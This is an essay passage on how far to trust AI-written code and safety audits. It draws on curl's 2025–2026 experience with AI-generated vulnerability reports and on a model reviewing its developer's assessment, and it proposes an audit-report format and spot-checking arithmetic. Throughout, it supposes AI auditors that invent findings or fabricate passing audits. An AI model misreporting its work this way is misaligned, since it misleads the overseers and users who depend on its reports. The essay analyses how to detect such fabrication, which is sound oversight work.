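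Two months later, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each submission occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Even at the low end, that is 30 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability. Invented details take time to check because the reader has to look for a function before concluding that it isn't there.

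By that autumn, this had begun to change. Two people using AI tools sent the project more than 400 reports of suspected problems. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, praised the quality of the reports and found few obvious false alarms. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics journal, credited one of the two, Joshua Rogers, with finding 50 real flaws that conventional static analysis had missed.

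In October 2026, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent submissions. Many now include a reproducer, a small program or command that triggers the problem.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that three were not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

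Of the problems the audit listed, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% needed repair. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. The scanner's evidence was mostly sound but its labels were inflated, and the maintainers could tell the two apart because they could examine each problem themselves.

### Findings and clean results

The curl reports, in which models identified flaws that years of human review had missed, are good evidence that current models can check code well, and a project that ignored such reports would leave its users exposed. But believing a finding with a reproducer takes very little trust in the audit. Anyone can run the reproducer, and if the program crashes, it doesn't matter how the model found the flaw or whether its account of the search is true.

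A clean result gives the reader nothing comparable to run. Curl's experience over the year also shows that one should infer little about the code an auditor doesn't mention. In June, Stenberg (2026) reported that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and had listed 22 issues. The release planned for October fixed 22 vulnerabilities from various sources, and the scanner found five more in November. Some may have been in code added since June, but earlier auditors had evidently missed others.

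A better checker lowers the risk of a defect much less when some audits are fabricated. If the company's checker caught 99% of defects instead of 90%, the chance of a defect after a real pass would fall from 2.6% to 0.3%. With 30% of audits fabricated, the chance of a defect after a reported pass would fall only from 8.7% to 7.4%, because nearly all the defective programs that passed would never have been checked.

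Accurate findings also take work to handle. Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to recover from the workload, a break that Stenberg (2026) called possibly their best decision in a long while. People who can barely keep up with real findings have little time to question an audit that reports no problems.

### A developer's review of its own assessment

Some audits concern evidence that outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic assesses whether each new Claude model behaves as intended, and its system card for Mythos 5 has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had Mythos Preview read a nearly final draft of the assessment and gave it access to related internal discussions.

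A model-written audit should change one's mind only to the extent that the reviewer would write something different about a misleading assessment than about an accurate one. Access to internal discussions could make that difference large, because the reviewer might notice a concern that staff raised but the draft left out. The reviewer could also catch plain mistakes, such as the miscaptioned honesty chart in an earlier system card.

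The audit is also less valuable because Anthropic trained the reviewer, selected the material it saw, and decided what to publish. A problem that nobody at the company noticed would be missing from both the draft and the discussions. The reviewer may also share habits with the model it assessed, although Jin and colleagues' results on medical images provide little evidence about how much that matters here.

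Praise from such a reviewer should change a reader's mind only slightly, since the reviewer would probably give it whether or not the assessment was sound. Specific criticism is better evidence, because a company has little reason to publish an unfounded complaint about itself and readers can compare the complaint with the rest of the document.

### What a reader needs to check an audit

Sion and April propose a report that gives each requirement its own status (verified, partly verified, violated or not verified) and states the methods used, the strength of the evidence and what remains unchecked. They advise against combining these into one trust score, because nobody knows how to weigh such different kinds of evidence. They haven't tested whether the format helps people make better decisions.

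| What the audit should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the artifact | The reader applies an old pass to a new version |
| A verdict on each requirement, including "not checked" | A narrow check looks like a broad one |
| A reproducer, command or log entry for each claim | An invented crash looks like a real one |
| What the auditor saw beforehand, such as the builder's explanation, tool notes or an earlier verdict | Two audits look independent when one repeats the other |
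| Tests that failed to run, and the builder's objections | Broken test software looks like a broken program |
| The checker's results on planted errors and clean originals | The reader can't estimate what a pass is worth |

The third row is hardest to satisfy when the audit reports a pass. The auditor can still list the inputs it tried and their results, or report details it could learn only from the artifact. It can also point to records that the model couldn't have written. The reader can then check a random sample of entries instead of repeating the audit. If the auditor invented 30% of its entries, a sample of ten would include at least one invention about 97% of the time.

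Checking a single log entry can be as useful as running another audit. In the earlier example of the company whose model fabricates 30% of its audits, suppose someone opens one log entry cited in an audit that passed. A fabricated audit would fail this inspection nine times out of ten, and a real one would always pass it. If the entry passes, the chance of a defect falls from 8.7% to about 3.5%, the same as after a second, fully independent audit that also passes. Opening more entries can lower it only to 2.6%, because a real audit still misses one defect in ten.
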